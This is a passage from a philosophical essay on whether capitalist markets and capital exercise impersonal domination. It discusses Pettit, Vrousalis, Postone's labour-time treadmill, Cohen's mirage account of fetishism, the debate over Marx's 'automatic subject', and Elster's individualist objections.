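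The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains why republicans want this restriction. Domination is a complaint against other people, which nobody can have against the weather. Without a limit like this, domination would also be everywhere, because some collection of people could always stop a given person from doing something if they all joined in. The customers who ruin the second kettle firm are such a collection, though they have never met and none of them decided that the firm should fail. Pettit and Lovett think a market can help some people dominate others but cannot itself dominate anyone.

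William Clare Roberts, a political theorist, disputes this in *Marx's Inferno*. In the interview *Dismantling Domination*, C. J. Polychroniou credits him with placing Marx in the republican tradition. On Roberts's reading of Marx, a producer in a market has to consider what will make the most profit, regardless of what they think is worth making, much as a slave has to consider what the master will allow before deciding what to do. Neither can contest the power they face. A firm can respond to the market only by selling something better or cheaper, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. Roberts told Polychroniou that the market's impersonal domination "mediates and transforms" the other forms of domination people experience, and he does not think it replaces the power of bosses.

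The comparison shows how little an owner's own judgement may count, but it is weaker on the point that matters most to Pettit. If domination means that someone has discretion over another person's life, the second kettle-maker has no master, because he is constrained by a price rather than by a person who could change his mind.

The case of a worker without a job is harder for Pettit. The encyclopedia draws it from Alex Gourevitch's work on the labour republicans, who saw domination in the structure of capitalist society as well as in particular bosses. Someone who is out of work today but will have to accept a boss by the end of the month has already lost the freedom to refuse. No particular boss can explain that loss, because the worker does not have one yet.

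Vrousalis (2020), in *The Capitalist Cage*, explains this loss while keeping the idea that only agents dominate. He imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If she fell in by chance, this is domination between two individuals. It becomes structural if a third party pushes women, and only women, into pits. Vrousalis calls this third party a regulator, a role that a person, an institution or a social norm can fill. Under capitalism, the state helps to fill this role by upholding the arrangements that leave workers dependent on owners. The owners then have power over workers as a class without having to plan together or share an intention. Gädeke (2019) also thinks domination has a structural side, which distinguishes it from a mugger's opportunistic power over whoever happens to pass.

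Vrousalis argues that class power lies behind the market, and that people who say the structure itself dominates confuse what makes domination possible with who does the dominating. He compares the structure to a cathedral roof, which helps give the walls their power to support one another but does not have that power itself. By the same reasoning, having to cut wages to survive competition does not make an owner dominated, just as having to follow rules does not make a prison guard a prisoner.

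This account works well for workers and their employers, but less well for a hand-loom weaver who owned a loom and employed nobody. Vrousalis allows that capital can control labour through credit or trade as well as wages, so he could say that merchants dominated the weavers who owed them money, but it is hard to identify who dominated a weaver without debts.

Mau argues that class is an important part of the explanation, because competition could not rule a whole society unless most people had to sell their labour. But their lack of property does not explain why production takes place in competing firms, since a single state employer could in principle hire everyone. Mau also distinguishes several senses in which capital's power is impersonal. Pettit could accept that workers depend on no particular employer, that no one person moves a market price, and that the pressure acts on people through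 their surroundings. He would reject only Mau's further claim that the power belongs to a social logic and not to any person or group.

The encyclopedia takes its example of mastery without a human master from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who describes warehouse and delivery workers managed by software. The software sets their workloads and can reduce their paid hours or dismiss them, and they usually have no way to challenge it. A republican would reply that the company dominates these workers, because it chose the software and could switch it off. It seems right that the company should answer to the workers. But whether it could switch the software off and still match its rivals' prices depends on the market it sells in.

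The dispute over the word "domination" therefore only partly affects the critics' claim that any power a human product seems to have is really some people's power over others. Vrousalis's account supports this claim for owners' power over workers. But no owner in Staffordshire could excuse the others from competing, and the potters would have needed their law just as much if everyone had called their position a constraint instead.

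## Postone's account of domination by labour time

Vrousalis attributes the power behind the market to a class. Moishe Postone thought the most basic kind of power under capitalism belongs to nobody, not even to owners as a class. On his account, labour time dominates people and could continue to do so in a country with no private owners. He set out the theory in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993; Brazilian edition *Tempo, trabalho e dominação social*, 2014) and restated it shortly before his death in *The Current Crisis and the Anachronism of Value* (2017).

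### The quarrel with traditional Marxism

Postone uses "traditional Marxism" to mean any reading that defines capitalism as private property and markets, and domination as the exploitation of one class by another. On such readings, labour is the source of wealth in every society, and capitalists keep part of that wealth because they own the factories. Socialism would correct this by handing the factories to the workers or their state, and the work itself could stay much as it was.

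Postone accepts that capitalists exploit workers, but he objects that traditional Marxists criticise capitalism on behalf of labour, when the kind of labour people do under capitalism is part of what needs criticising. He also thinks that twentieth-century history counts against them. Growth in the advanced capitalist countries was fairly slow in the first half of the century, more than doubled in the middle decades, when inequality was lowest, and slowed again after the early 1970s as inequality rose. In his view, communist countries followed a similar pattern. He reasons that if such different governments all ran into similar limits, something must have constrained them that a change of owners did not remove.

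### Labour as the link between people

Postone argues that in most earlier societies, custom, kinship or open power determined who did which work and who received the product. A serf handed over grain because he was the lord's serf. Under capitalism, a dentist fills teeth and uses her pay to buy bread and shoes made by people she will never meet. Her labour both repairs teeth and gives her a claim on other people's products. Postone calls the second function social mediation, and he thinks labour performs it for a whole society only under capitalism.

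Christopher Arthur, another interpreter of Marx, thinks Postone has the order of labour and money backwards. In a barter economy, a dentist can get bread only from a baker who has toothache. Labour gives a claim on products in general only where there is money, so Arthur concludes that money comes first and makes different kinds of work equivalent. Murthy, in *Reconfiguring Historical Time*, an introduction to Postone's work, replies that money existed in earlier societies without having this effect. This shows that money alone is not enough to make different kinds of work equivalent, but not that labour comes first. A society where labour gives a general claim on products probably needs both money and a population that lives by selling.

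Postone's reading of Marx is also open to question. Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Postone's "Resolution" of Marx's Imaginary Contradiction* objects that Marx used "abstract labour" to mean homogeneous human labour and never suggested that this was a misleading appearance. This may make Postone a less reliable guide to *Capital*, but his main argument about labour time can still hold.

The main argument does need a distinction that Marx certainly drew, between value and material wealth. Material wealth consists of useful things, and people measure it by counting them, so two coats are more wealth than one because they can clothe two people. A society's material wealth depends on knowledge, organisation and natural conditions as well as on work. Value depends only on socially necessary labour time. If a wet spring doubles the hay on every farm, the farmers have twice as much feed for the same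 work, but the whole crop has no more value than last year's.

### The treadmill

Postone saw a repeating pattern in Marx's example of the hand-loom weavers, whose cloth lost half its value. He and Barbara Brick called this pattern a treadmill as early as 1982, in a passage that Winn reproduces in *The treadmill of capitalism*.

Suppose weavers normally make 20 yards of cloth an hour. Each yard then counts for 3 minutes of labour, and an hour's work yields 60 minutes of value. One mill installs a loom that makes 40 yards an hour. Everyone else still needs 3 minutes for a yard, so the mill can sell its cloth as if it had taken that long, and an hour there can yield up to 120 minutes of value. The figure will usually be lower because the mill, like the first kettle firm, may have to cut its price. Once the other mills install the same loom, a yard counts for 1.5 minutes and an hour yields 60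 minutes of value again.

| | Yards made in an hour | Minutes of value per yard | Minutes of value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old loom | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| One mill has the new loom | 40 | 3 | up to 120 |
| Everyone has the new loom | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| A weaver who keeps the old loom after that | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |

If the normal output is *q* yards an hour, a producer who makes *x* yards an hour gets 60 × *x*/*q* minutes of value for each hour worked. A mill gains by raising its own *x*, but when all the mills do so, *q* rises too and *x*/*q* goes back to 1.

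Postone's version adds a claim about the whole economy to the kettle example. The economy now has twice as much cloth but no more value. This is partly true by definition, since an hour of normal labour counts as an hour however much cloth it produces. The definition matters because Postone thinks firms pursue value, not cloth. Once the new looms arrived, a society that measured its wealth in cloth could choose between having twice as much and sending the weavers home at midday. But a single mill that sent its weavers home at midday would take in half as much value as its rivals.

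Postone uses the treadmill to explain why generations of labour-saving machines have saved less labour than people might have expected. Winn, in *Real subsumption*, reproduces a 2012 passage in which Postone notes that English workers fought for a ten-hour day in the 1840s and later workers for an eight-hour day, but that working time in the United States has risen since 1973, while many people have too little work or none. The shorter days also complicate his explanation, because workers won them while the treadmill was supposedly running. The treadmill therefore does not fix how long people work, but only makes it costly for any one firm to let them work less.

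Owners want surplus-value, and higher productivity can increase it lastingly, though by less each time. Suppose weavers work eight hours a day, and four of those hours cover the value of what they live on. The other four are surplus. If productivity doubles in every industry and the weavers' standard of living stays the same, two hours cover what they live on and the surplus rises to six. A second doubling raises it to seven, and a third raises it to seven and a half, by which time the output of goods has grown eightfold.

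Postone uses this gap to explain environmental damage. Because the mass of goods grows so much faster than surplus-value, firms need more and more raw material and energy for each further gain in surplus-value. The arithmetic assumes that workers' living standards stay the same, but over the long run they have not. If wages buy twice as many goods whenever productivity doubles, the surplus stays at four hours and the gap is even wider.

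### Abstract time, historical time and the missing ruler

When a weaver has to make 40 yards of cloth in an hour, where 20 were once enough, the hour still has sixty minutes. Postone uses two notions of time to separate what has changed from what has not.

Abstract time consists of equal units that pass at the same rate whatever happens in them. People have not always measured time this way. A cook might boil an egg for as long as it took to say a prayer, and a farmer might work until dark. Postone calls time that depends on events concrete time. The mechanical clock, invented in the fourteenth century, helped to detach time from events. Lewis Mumford, whom Ike quotes in *Time*, considered it more important to modern industry than the steam engine.

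Postone uses "historical time" to mean the movement of the standard itself, from 20 yards an hour to 40 and then perhaps to 80. Clocks don't measure this movement, but it determines how much a weaver must produce for an hour's work to count as an hour. The philosopher Peter Osborne complains that Postone sometimes treats historical time as a kind of concrete time and sometimes as the result of concrete and abstract time interacting. Postone's wording makes the complaint understandable. Murthy answers that historical time is concrete in a special sense, because it depends on changes in productivity but matters only where people already measure work by the hour.

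Workers' disputes with their employers changed along with the way they measured time. Postone told Hamza and Ruda, in *An interview with Moishe Postone* (2016), that many early workers fought against the discipline of the clock itself. Within a few generations, workers took the clock for granted and fought over the length of the working day. The Factory Act of 1844, with its public clock, illustrates this later stage.

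Postone says that domination by time "has no determinate locus". Nobody sets the standard of 40 yards. A foreman may order the weavers to keep up with it and an owner may dismiss those who cannot, but both pass on a requirement that arises from what all the other mills do. Postone describes this requirement as a general norm that producers create by their own actions and then have to obey. He does not deny that foremen and owners have power, only that their combined powers account for the pressure on everyone. The argument from social origin depends on the claim that they do.

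### Capital as Hegel's Geist

Hegel thought that history has a direction because a single subject develops through it. He called this subject *Geist* ("spirit" or "mind"), meaning something like a shared human mind that comes to know itself through the societies it creates. In the 1920s the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács gave this role to the working class, whereas Postone gives it to capital. Marx applies Hegel's terms "substance" and "subject" to capital, and Postone concludes from this that Marx thought history does have a logic of its own, as Hegel claimed, but only under capitalism. Capital, Postone writes, "although constituted by humans, becomes independent of their wills".

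The comparison between capital and Hegel's *Geist* has limits. Murthy explains that capital has no knowledge of itself and no final purpose towards which it develops. *Geist* completes itself at the end of its history, whereas Postone thinks that capital, if it ends, will give way to a different form of life. Arthur still finds the comparison useful, and suggests how something without a mind could count as a subject. For Hegel, a subject in the barest sense is whatever can bring different things under one general concept and treat them accordingly. Capital does this in a cotton mill, where yarn, looms and weavers all count as means of increasing value, and the owners and managers supply the consciousness that capital lacks.

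"Independent of their wills" can mean that no person or firm can lower the standard by wishing to, which follows from the treadmill. It can also mean that people could not change the standard even by acting together, but Postone cannot intend this, because he hopes that they will abolish it. The weaker meaning is enough for a reply to the argument from social origin, and one can accept it without accepting Hegel. The name *Geist* adds the idea of a direction, which the treadmill does support, since a mill gains by making cloth faster than its rivals and loses by making it more slowly.

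### Why public ownership might not be enough

If nobody in particular exercises the power, removing the owners need not remove it. The Soviet Union abolished most private ownership of industry and replaced most markets with central planning, so many traditional Marxists thought it had left capitalism behind, however badly its rulers behaved. *The Master of Time* (González Rúa and Martín, 2019) explains why Postone disagreed. The Soviet Union restricted the market but kept wage labour and the modern factory. Its rulers had changed how the country distributed its products much more than how people made them.

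Postone's book proposal, *Critical Theory and the Twentieth Century*, describes the years from about 1947 to the early 1970s as a period when states in both East and West seemed to have mastered their economies. Both arrangements then broke down, and he infers from this timing that neither kind of state had ever controlled capital's dynamic.

Two economies can decline in the same decades for different reasons, so the parallel is weak evidence. Postone's own definitions are a bigger problem for his argument. He says that where material wealth is the dominant form of wealth, people distribute it through open social relations, including relations of power and conscious decisions. Soviet planners set many targets in tonnes and metres and allocated the goods by order. That looks more like material wealth under a command system than like value. The treadmill also didn't work normally inside the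 plan, because a mill that made 20 yards when others made 40 could stay open as long as the ministry covered its losses.

The theory works better for competition between countries. A state-owned mill that sells its cloth abroad has to match the foreign mills' 40 yards or find someone to pay for the difference, and its manager will press the weavers much as a private owner would. The Soviet Union competed with the West partly in weapons and industrial strength, not in cloth, but it could not ignore how much Western workers produced in an hour. So public ownership in one country can leave much of the pressure in place, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than that the Soviet economy was capitalist.

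Postone thinks the treadmill would stop only if labour time ceased to be the measure of wealth and people no longer had to sell their labour to get a share of what society makes. Science and machinery have made this possible because output depends less and less on hours of work, though under capitalism the result is unemployment instead of leisure. Workers would abolish the kind of work that makes them a working class, rather than take over the factories and remain workers. They would also have to redesign production, since firms had organised it to yield surplus-value. Postone writes that people could then become "the subjects of their own social practices", in a passage from his 1993 book that Autonomies (2018) quotes in a tribute to him.

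Postone did not expect capitalism to collapse by itself. He told Hamza and Ruda that it keeps getting closer to its limit without reaching it, so any change has to come from people who want something else. He said much less about how they would run the alternative. Someone would still have to decide how much cloth to make and who should have it, and he had ruled out a return to small local communities as firmly as he had criticised the Soviet model.

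### Whether class drops out of the theory

In 2004 the journal *Historical Materialism* (Volume 12, Issue 3) published a symposium on Postone's book. In the title of his contribution, Werner Bonefeld called the book a courageous but unsuccessful attempt to banish class antagonism from Marx's critique.

*Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007), a long review in the Brighton libertarian Marxist magazine Aufheben, gives reasons for a similar verdict. Labour as a way of acquiring other people's products fairly describes the work of a dentist with her own practice or a weaver with his own loom. Someone who owns neither works because other people own what she would need to make a living. Aufheben argues that Postone loses sight of this because he treats the opening of *Capital*, which deals with exchange between independent producers, as the essence of capitalism, and what Marx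 adds later about wages and property as its surface.

In the interview with Hamza and Ruda, Postone answers that class struggle takes place within forms such as value and wage labour, which shape it. He therefore refuses to treat it as the reality hidden beneath them. Stoetzler, a more sympathetic reader, still includes class struggle among the forces that drive capitalism in Postone's account. It could do so, for example, when weavers win higher wages and so give their employer a reason to buy faster looms.

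But this does not answer the point about property. The treadmill explains why anyone who sells cloth has to keep up, whether an independent weaver or a mill full of hired hands, but not why so many people have only their labour to sell. To explain that, Postone needs something like Mau's account of a population cut off from land and tools, which he can add without giving up the treadmill.

Aufheben also considers the theory flimsy, because Postone claims to explain the Soviet Union and late twentieth-century capitalism but analyses neither in any detail. Postone partly answers this objection in his 2017 essay. Besides giving figures on growth, he notes that manufacturing's share of the American economy was about the same as in 1965, although the number of manufacturing jobs had fallen. This fits the treadmill, but automation could also explain it without any theory of value. The growth figures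 fit less well, because the treadmill ran throughout the century and so cannot by itself explain why growth sped up and then slowed down. Postone proposes that surplus-value became harder to produce after the post-war boom, but he says explicitly that this is only a suggestion.

### Who could bring about a change

If capital shapes people's thinking as well as their work, it is hard to see where they would get the idea of abolishing it. Aufheben thinks Postone has described a closed system and cannot answer this. Postone replies that the system is not closed, because capitalism creates the means for a different life while keeping people from using them. For example, a weaver who works ten hours a day at a loom that could make all the cloth her town needs in two hours can question this from within capitalism.

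Calhoun, in *Moishe Postone and the Transcendence of Capitalism* (2020), makes the friendly objection that people also learn what a better life might be like from activities that capitalism has never fully organised, such as caring for relatives, running a cooperative or doing scholarly work. Many English radicals of the early nineteenth century were artisans trying to avoid becoming factory workers, and their idea of good work influenced later socialists. Postone distrusted movements that looked to the past, and he distrusted "resistance" as an aim in itself, since people under economic pressure often turn on immigrants or Jews. Calhoun still seems right, because the treadmill forces most firms to compete on labour time but does not force every part of life to follow the same rule.

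Arthur calls the working class a "counter-subject", meaning that it can oppose capital and eventually end it. For Postone, workers' labour is the basis of capital, not its opposite. The socialist group Workers' Liberty, which disputes this, quotes his view that workers' struggles have done much to make capitalism more democratic and humane, but that a working-class victory would not bring about socialism. The record so far favours Postone. Jackson notes that little evidence has supported Lukács's confidence in the revolutionary powers of the working class.

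Still, workers have some power over capital because it depends on their labour. If the weavers stop work, the mill makes no cloth and no profit. Murthy therefore thinks that Postone left workers an essential part to play, and cites Postone's condition that their movement must defend their interests while questioning the kind of work that gives them those interests. The Lancashire men who would have accepted less pay for a ten-hour day went a small way towards meeting this condition, though they were still bargaining over hours of work.

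## Whether capital's power is real or an illusion

Postone's account of domination by labour time treats capital's power as real. But Marx also wrote about fetishism. In ordinary speech, a fetish is an object that people credit with powers it does not have. If capital is a fetish in that sense, the hand-loom weavers gave in to something they had only imagined, and a good explanation should have freed them. Marx's readers disagree about how much of capital's power is illusion, and about whether "automatic subject" describes capital itself or only how it looks to people who buy and sell.

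### What producers see correctly

Marx compares value with sight and then explains why the comparison fails. A ripe tomato looks red, and the redness seems to belong to the tomato, although it is partly an effect on the optic nerve. But light does pass from the tomato to the eye, whereas nothing physical connects the tomato with its price. Marx remarks that no chemist has ever discovered exchange-value in a pearl or a diamond. He finds a closer comparison in religion, where beings people have imagined seem to lead lives of their own.

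Marx did not think fetishism was simply a mistake on the producers' part. He writes that because producers work separately and come into contact only through exchange, the relations between their labours appear to them "as what they really are, material relations between persons and social relations between things". Suppose a roofer in Leeds drinks coffee from a farm in Colombia. He has never met the farmer, and the only link between his work and hers is the price of coffee. If new plantations elsewhere halve that price, a year of her work buys half as much, so she is right to think that her living depends on it.

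Osborne points out in *Commodity* that Marx locates the fetish character in the form of the commodity, not in anyone's psychology. Readers often miss this because they take commodity fetishism for a claim about people's excessive desire for goods.

That form depends on how people organise their work. Marx imagines Robinson Crusoe keeping a ledger of how many hours each product takes him. Crusoe is not ruled by these figures, because he can decide tomorrow to fish less and mend more. A peasant family that makes its own corn, yarn and clothes divides the work by age, sex and season, and nothing it makes for itself needs a price. A community of free people could plan its work together and share out the product. Marx presents these relations, along with those of medieval serfdom, as easy to understand, not as all good.

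Economists before Marx had connected value with labour time, and he considered this an important discovery. But he compares it with the discovery of the gases that make up air, after which "the atmosphere itself remained unaltered". Likewise, an economist who understands value still needs money to buy things. In Marx's view, the veil over production comes off only when freely associated people regulate production by a plan.

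The comparison is imperfect because people could agree to produce in some other way, while no agreement among chemists could have taken the oxygen out of the air. But people would have to act on the agreement together, since a single coffee farmer who understands this still gets the new price.

### Cohen's mirage

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), who tried to restate Marx's ideas with the precision of analytic philosophy, compared economic fetishism to a mirage rather than a hallucination. On a hot day, a driver sees what looks like water on the road because warm air near the surface bends light from the sky. A passenger sees it too, a camera would record it, and it remains after someone explains the optics. A hallucination, by contrast, comes from the mind of the person who has it. Cohen thought that the way people organise production creates the false appearance, and that the mind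 only registers it.

Cohen also distinguishes economic fetishes from religious ones. A wooden idol worshipped for bringing rain does not bring it. He allows for odd exceptions, such as worshippers who might really go mad if their idol fell off its pedestal, because they believe they would. Commodities and capital, however, do have the powers that people see in them. Goods exchange for other goods, and capital yields a profit. The illusion is that these powers are inherent, when they derive from the work of production.

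Cohen takes from Marx two explanations of why workers' abilities can seem to come from capital. First, ten workers can lift a beam that none of them could lift alone. Their employer pays for ten separate days of labour and nothing extra for their combined ability. Because that ability appears only once the ten are working for him, it looks like something his capital has contributed. Second, a worker whose skill is useless outside a particular kind of workshop, such as a tailor who has sewn only buttonholes for ten years, seems to owe the skill to the workshop.

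The illusion is strongest where money earns interest. Someone who puts £100 in a savings account and later finds £103 doesn't see the workers involved. The £3 has to come from production somewhere, but the connection is easy to overlook because a firm with an idle factory can go on paying interest for a while. According to Marx, some economists even supposed that interest would keep accruing if every capitalist lent money and none used it to produce anything.

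Little of this depends on the labour theory of value. Cohen notes that most of the doctrine would also fit a theory like the Italian economist Piero Sraffa's, in which the technical conditions of production as a whole determine values.

The mirage analogy explains why the appearance persists after people understand it, but not why the constraint does. A driver who recognises a mirage can drive through it, but the owner of the second kettle firm cannot sell kettles for £11 even if they understand perfectly why kettles now sell for £9.90. To explain the constraint, Cohen needs his other point, that capital's power is real but delegated. A police officer's power to stop traffic is also delegated, and drivers who know this still have to stop.

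"Delegation" is slightly misleading here, because a government appoints the officer and can dismiss her, while nobody appointed the price of kettles. Still, Cohen's distinction weakens step 3 of the argument from social origin, which says that crediting a human product with power of its own is fetishism. On his reading, that charge applies to people who think the power is built into the thing, but not to people who think the thing has power because of how others have arranged their work. The charge therefore doesn't establish how much power the thing has.

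### Real abstraction in an ordinary purchase

If capital's power does not depend on what people believe, something they do must sustain it. The German philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel (1899–1990) looked for it in commodity exchange. In *Intellectual and Manual Labour* (1970), he described a "real abstraction", which originates in people's actions rather than in their thinking.

A botanist who groups oaks and pines together as trees abstracts in thought, and the trees stay as they were. In a sale, people abstract through what they do, without having to think about it. Suppose a woman buys an umbrella for £12. Her thoughts are concrete, because she wonders whether it will fit in her bag and whether green suits her. The shop assistant is thinking about lunch. But nobody may use the umbrella while it is for sale, and both of them act as if it will stay exactly as it is until someone pays. At the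 till, its colour and size no longer matter. It counts as £12, the same as four cups of coffee at £3, and her £12 counts the same whether she earned it by nursing or by selling insurance.

The botanist's abstraction has no effect on an oak, but the one at the till can affect the people who made the umbrella. If another factory sells similar umbrellas for £6, they may lose their jobs, however skilled they are.

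The purchase does not prove that labour is what goods have in common, because shoppers treat unlike things as equal whatever explains the prices. Sohn-Rethel also argued that Greek philosophers owed their abstract concepts to the spread of coined money, but that claim is far more speculative, and the umbrella example does not depend on it.

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, quoted in a Perlego study guide, concluded from this line of thought that people are fetishists "in practice, not in theory". The guide's example is someone who buys a new phone despite seeing through the advertising. That example is about desire, so it repeats the confusion Osborne warns against. A better example is a plumber who knows that a banknote is only printed paper but accepts it as payment because the baker will accept it too.

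Sommer and Wolf say that people treat money's power to buy things as a natural property of money, like the warmth of a down jacket. They think trade depends on this confusion. In Žižek's version, trade requires only that people act as if money had this power by nature. That seems better, because the plumber is not confused and trade goes on anyway.

### Whether "automatic subject" describes capital

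Someone can accept all this and still doubt that value is a subject. Some writers, including Postone and Christopher Arthur, think Marx meant the phrase as a description of something real. Postone identified capital with Hegel's *Geist*. Arthur argues that capital really has the structure Hegel gave to his concepts, because exchange actually sets aside the differences between goods. He is not praising capital or Hegel, since he thinks a society in which abstractions govern people is upside down. Bensch similarly writes that what Hegel considered the true is, for Marx, in fact the false.

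The Initiative Sozialistisches Forum (ISF), a political group in Freiburg, went furthest, holding that the phrase "automatic subject" is objectively incomprehensible and that even Marx went wrong when he tried to make sense of it. It compared trying to understand capital as an automatic subject to trying to conceive of God.

#### The critical reading

In *Automatski subjekt?*, a lecture directed mainly against the ISF, Behre and Rakowitz (2001) reply that Marx did make sense of the automatic subject, by refuting the idea. Following the order of *Capital*, they argue that once Marx has shown that buying and selling cannot produce capital's growth, anyone who still looks for its source in the market can only appeal to an occult power. Marx instead traces the growth to unpaid labour, so he no longer needs the idea that value breeds by itself. They add that if "automatic subject" had been an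 adequate description, readers could have stopped there, because the rest of the book could only have described or admired God.

The best textual evidence for this reading comes from the third volume of *Capital*, which Behre and Rakowitz quote at length. Marx calls interest-bearing capital an "automatic fetish" there and says that money comes to yield interest as naturally as a pear tree bears pears. He is plainly describing an illusion, and he uses the same adjective, "automatic", as in "automatic subject".

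They take the political side of their case from the theorist Werner Bonefeld. In *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (1995), Bonefeld criticises theorists, among them Bob Jessop, who begin with capital as a finished thing that has its own requirements. These theorists ask what capital produces but no longer ask how people produce capital. Their definitions are then circular, since they define capital as whatever produces capital. Bonefeld starts instead from a sentence by the philosopher Max Horkheimer: "human beings produce, through their own labor, a reality which increasingly enslaves them." He wants to hold on to both claims, that people produce this reality and that it enslaves them. Some Marxists keep only the enslaving reality, while others imagine a free, creative person who stands outside it and is merely oppressed by it.

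Bonefeld fears that workers' struggles will look like minor events inside a machine, while experts stand above them and explain how it works. This is a reasonable worry about how people use a theory, but it does not show that the theory is false.

#### Sommer and Wolf's reply

Sommer and Wolf think that Behre and Rakowitz have refuted a false belief about the automatic subject, that value grows out of itself, and mistaken this for getting rid of the automatic subject. Marx does refute that belief, but people still keep capital's circuit in motion through their own dealings, as the mill owner and the spinner do. Marx writes this circuit as M–C–P–C′–M′, where P stands for production and C′ for goods worth more than those the owner bought. For Sommer and Wolf, this circuit is the automatic subject, and there is nothing occult about it. Explaining it doesn't stop capital from being an automatic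 subject, just as explaining commodity fetishism doesn't stop commodities from being exchanged.

Behre and Rakowitz are right that capital's power to grow by itself is an illusion. Marx's explanation of surplus-value shows that the growth that seemed to come from value comes from the spinner. But Sommer and Wolf are right about the pressure on the owner to repeat the circuit and on the spinner to come back the next day. That pressure is still real once it has been explained, much as someone who knows that a whirlpool is only water can still drown in it.

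Marx's manuscripts of the early 1860s contain material for both readings. In one passage, quoted in an editor's introduction to Bonefeld's essay, Marx says in his own voice that past labour becomes the "sovereign" of living labour. He means that someone else owns the tools, materials and even food that workers need, and that workers face these things as an independent power they themselves have produced. In another passage, Marx attributes the idea that the product controls the producer to economists who exaggerate the importance of machines and materials. He seems to have thought that the economists' picture was distorted but the workers' situation was real.

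Sommer and Wolf also answer Bonefeld. They agree that a theory with no room for human action is indefensible, but they think he overcorrects by setting class struggle against capital, when capital is already a relation between classes. They quote Marx's remark that he had to show both how capital produces and how it is produced. They insist that only people can dissolve what people have made. Their politics are closer to Bonefeld's than their tone suggests.

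#### Kurz and Heinrich

Robert Kurz (1943–2012), a German critic of capitalism, kept the idea of domination but rejected the idea that anyone or anything does the dominating. *La dictadura del fetiche* (Angulo Tarancón, 2017) lists "domination without a subject" among the recurring expressions of a school of thought about the commodity and its secret. In *Domination without a subject (part two)*, Kurz (2011) treats the phrase "automatic subject" as a metaphor for a paradox, because "automatism and subjectivity are mutually exclusive". He argues that the fetish has no consciousness and no location, and that people are not its puppets either, unless one can imagine "a puppet that pulls its own strings".

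The phrase "automatic subject" is less paradoxical than Kurz supposes. "Automaton" could once mean something that moves itself, and a subject in Hegel's sense need not have a mind, so "automatic" and "subject" clash mainly in their modern meanings.

He has better reasons for keeping the word "domination". People feel the constraints, and it would be false to tell them that the constraints don't exist because no one imposes them. Dropping the word would also give too many people an excuse. Kurz mentions officials who say they are only doing their duty, and men who politely acknowledge feminism and then explain that they merely carry out a social structure. Eskrigge, the Stockport magistrate who acquitted a fellow mill owner, could have made the same excuse. Competition may explain why he wanted long hours, but it did not force him to judge that case.

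Kurz is less convincing about where the domination comes from. He traces it to an unconscious form of consciousness that shapes everything people perceive and do, and he combines Marx with Kant and Freud to describe it. He then extends the idea to every society since human beings left the animal kingdom. The weavers' case doesn't require this explanation. A mill owner could say exactly why he bought a power-loom, and his customers could say why they bought the cheaper cloth. None of them intended to ruin the weavers, but their conscious choices had that result.

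Michael Heinrich, a German political scientist, also finds the phrase paradoxical but attaches less importance to the paradox. In *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital* (2004), he explains that "automatic" suggests something lifeless and "subject" whatever determines the course of the whole process. Capital is both, since it is lifeless but its growth determines what gets produced. Heinrich accepts that things have power over people in a capitalist society. They have it because people relate to them as commodities, and it is a mistake to think they would have it in any society. This view is close to Cohen's, and it keeps most of what Sommer and Wolf defend without requiring a definition of a subject.

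### Elster's demand for individuals

All these writers accept Marx's categories and argue about what follows from them, but the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster does not accept them. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), he argues that social events should in principle be explicable by what individuals want, believe and do, including their relations to one another. He objects when Marx explains an event by capital's aims or needs, because an event's usefulness to capital does not explain why it happened unless someone can show how that usefulness brought it about.

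The claim that unemployment exists because capital needs it to keep wages down mistakes an effect for a cause. Unemployment may well keep wages down, but an employer who replaces ten weavers with a loom does so to cut the cost of his own cloth. He has no reason to spend money to lower wages for every other employer in the county.

If this objection also disposed of the compulsion that Marx described, little would remain of the reply to the argument from social origin. The kettle firms provide a simple test. "Capital forced the second owner to buy the machine" becomes something like this:

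- Customers want kettles and would rather pay less for them.
- The first owner wants more profit and has more kettles than buyers, so she lowers the price to £9.90.
- The second owner wants to stay in business, but each of his kettles costs £10 to make.
- His bank will lend him money for a machine but not to cover losses.
- He buys the machine.

Capital is no longer part of the explanation, but the second owner still loses 10 pence on every kettle until he buys the machine. He is under the same compulsion, and it is easier to see where it comes from.

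Even if the second owner cared nothing for profit and wanted only to keep his forty workers in their jobs, he would still have to buy the machine, and he might have to dismiss some of them to pay for it. Elster's method is compatible with this result. But when a greedy owner and a kind one end up doing the same thing, the price explains more than their motives do, which is why people talk about structures.

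Claims about capital's needs are harder to defend, such as the claim that capital needed the Factory Acts because overwork was wearing out its labour force. Elster asks who acted on this need, and the historical evidence points instead to angry workers and to owners who resented rivals that broke the law. Anyone who explains the Acts by capital's need for them would also have to explain why the need took half a century to have its effect.

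Cohen disagreed with Elster, arguing that people can have good evidence that a thing's effects explain why it exists before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did with wings before Darwin. Elster replied that societies have no general equivalent of natural selection, so each explanation needs its own mechanism.

Market competition can sometimes make a trade seem to pursue a goal that none of its members has. Suppose the owners of ten bakeries decide by whim whether to buy better ovens, which make bread more cheaply. Customers drift towards the cheaper bread, and after some years the bakeries that remain are mostly those with the better ovens. An observer might say that the trade had been trying to make bread more cheaply, though no baker had that aim. Every step of this explanation refers to individuals and their actions, so Elster has no reason to object to it.

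Postone could answer that Elster takes for granted what needs explaining, such as why the bakers have to sell at all. But Elster can extend his list to include who owns the land, who pays rent, and what the constable does to those who don't. The full list would be very long, and it would be roughly what Sommer and Wolf mean by a structure that people make through their dealings with one another. If Postone thinks something is still missing, he has to say what it adds to the explanation of why the bakers keep up.

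### Three claims about capital

Much of the disagreement over "automatic subject" comes from treating three claims as one. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Who supports it | Who rejects or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital constrains people | Marx on fetishism, Cohen, Bonefeld, Behre and Rakowitz, Sommer and Wolf, Kurz, Heinrich | Elster accepts it once it is restated in terms of individuals |
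| Capital behaves as if it had a goal | Marx on M–C–M′, Sommer and Wolf, Heinrich, Postone | Behre and Rakowitz accept that production serves enrichment but deny that value grows by itself; Elster asks for a mechanism |
| Capital is an agent | The ISF; Arthur and Postone only in Hegel's sense, which requires no mind | Bonefeld, Behre and Rakowitz, Kurz, Elster |

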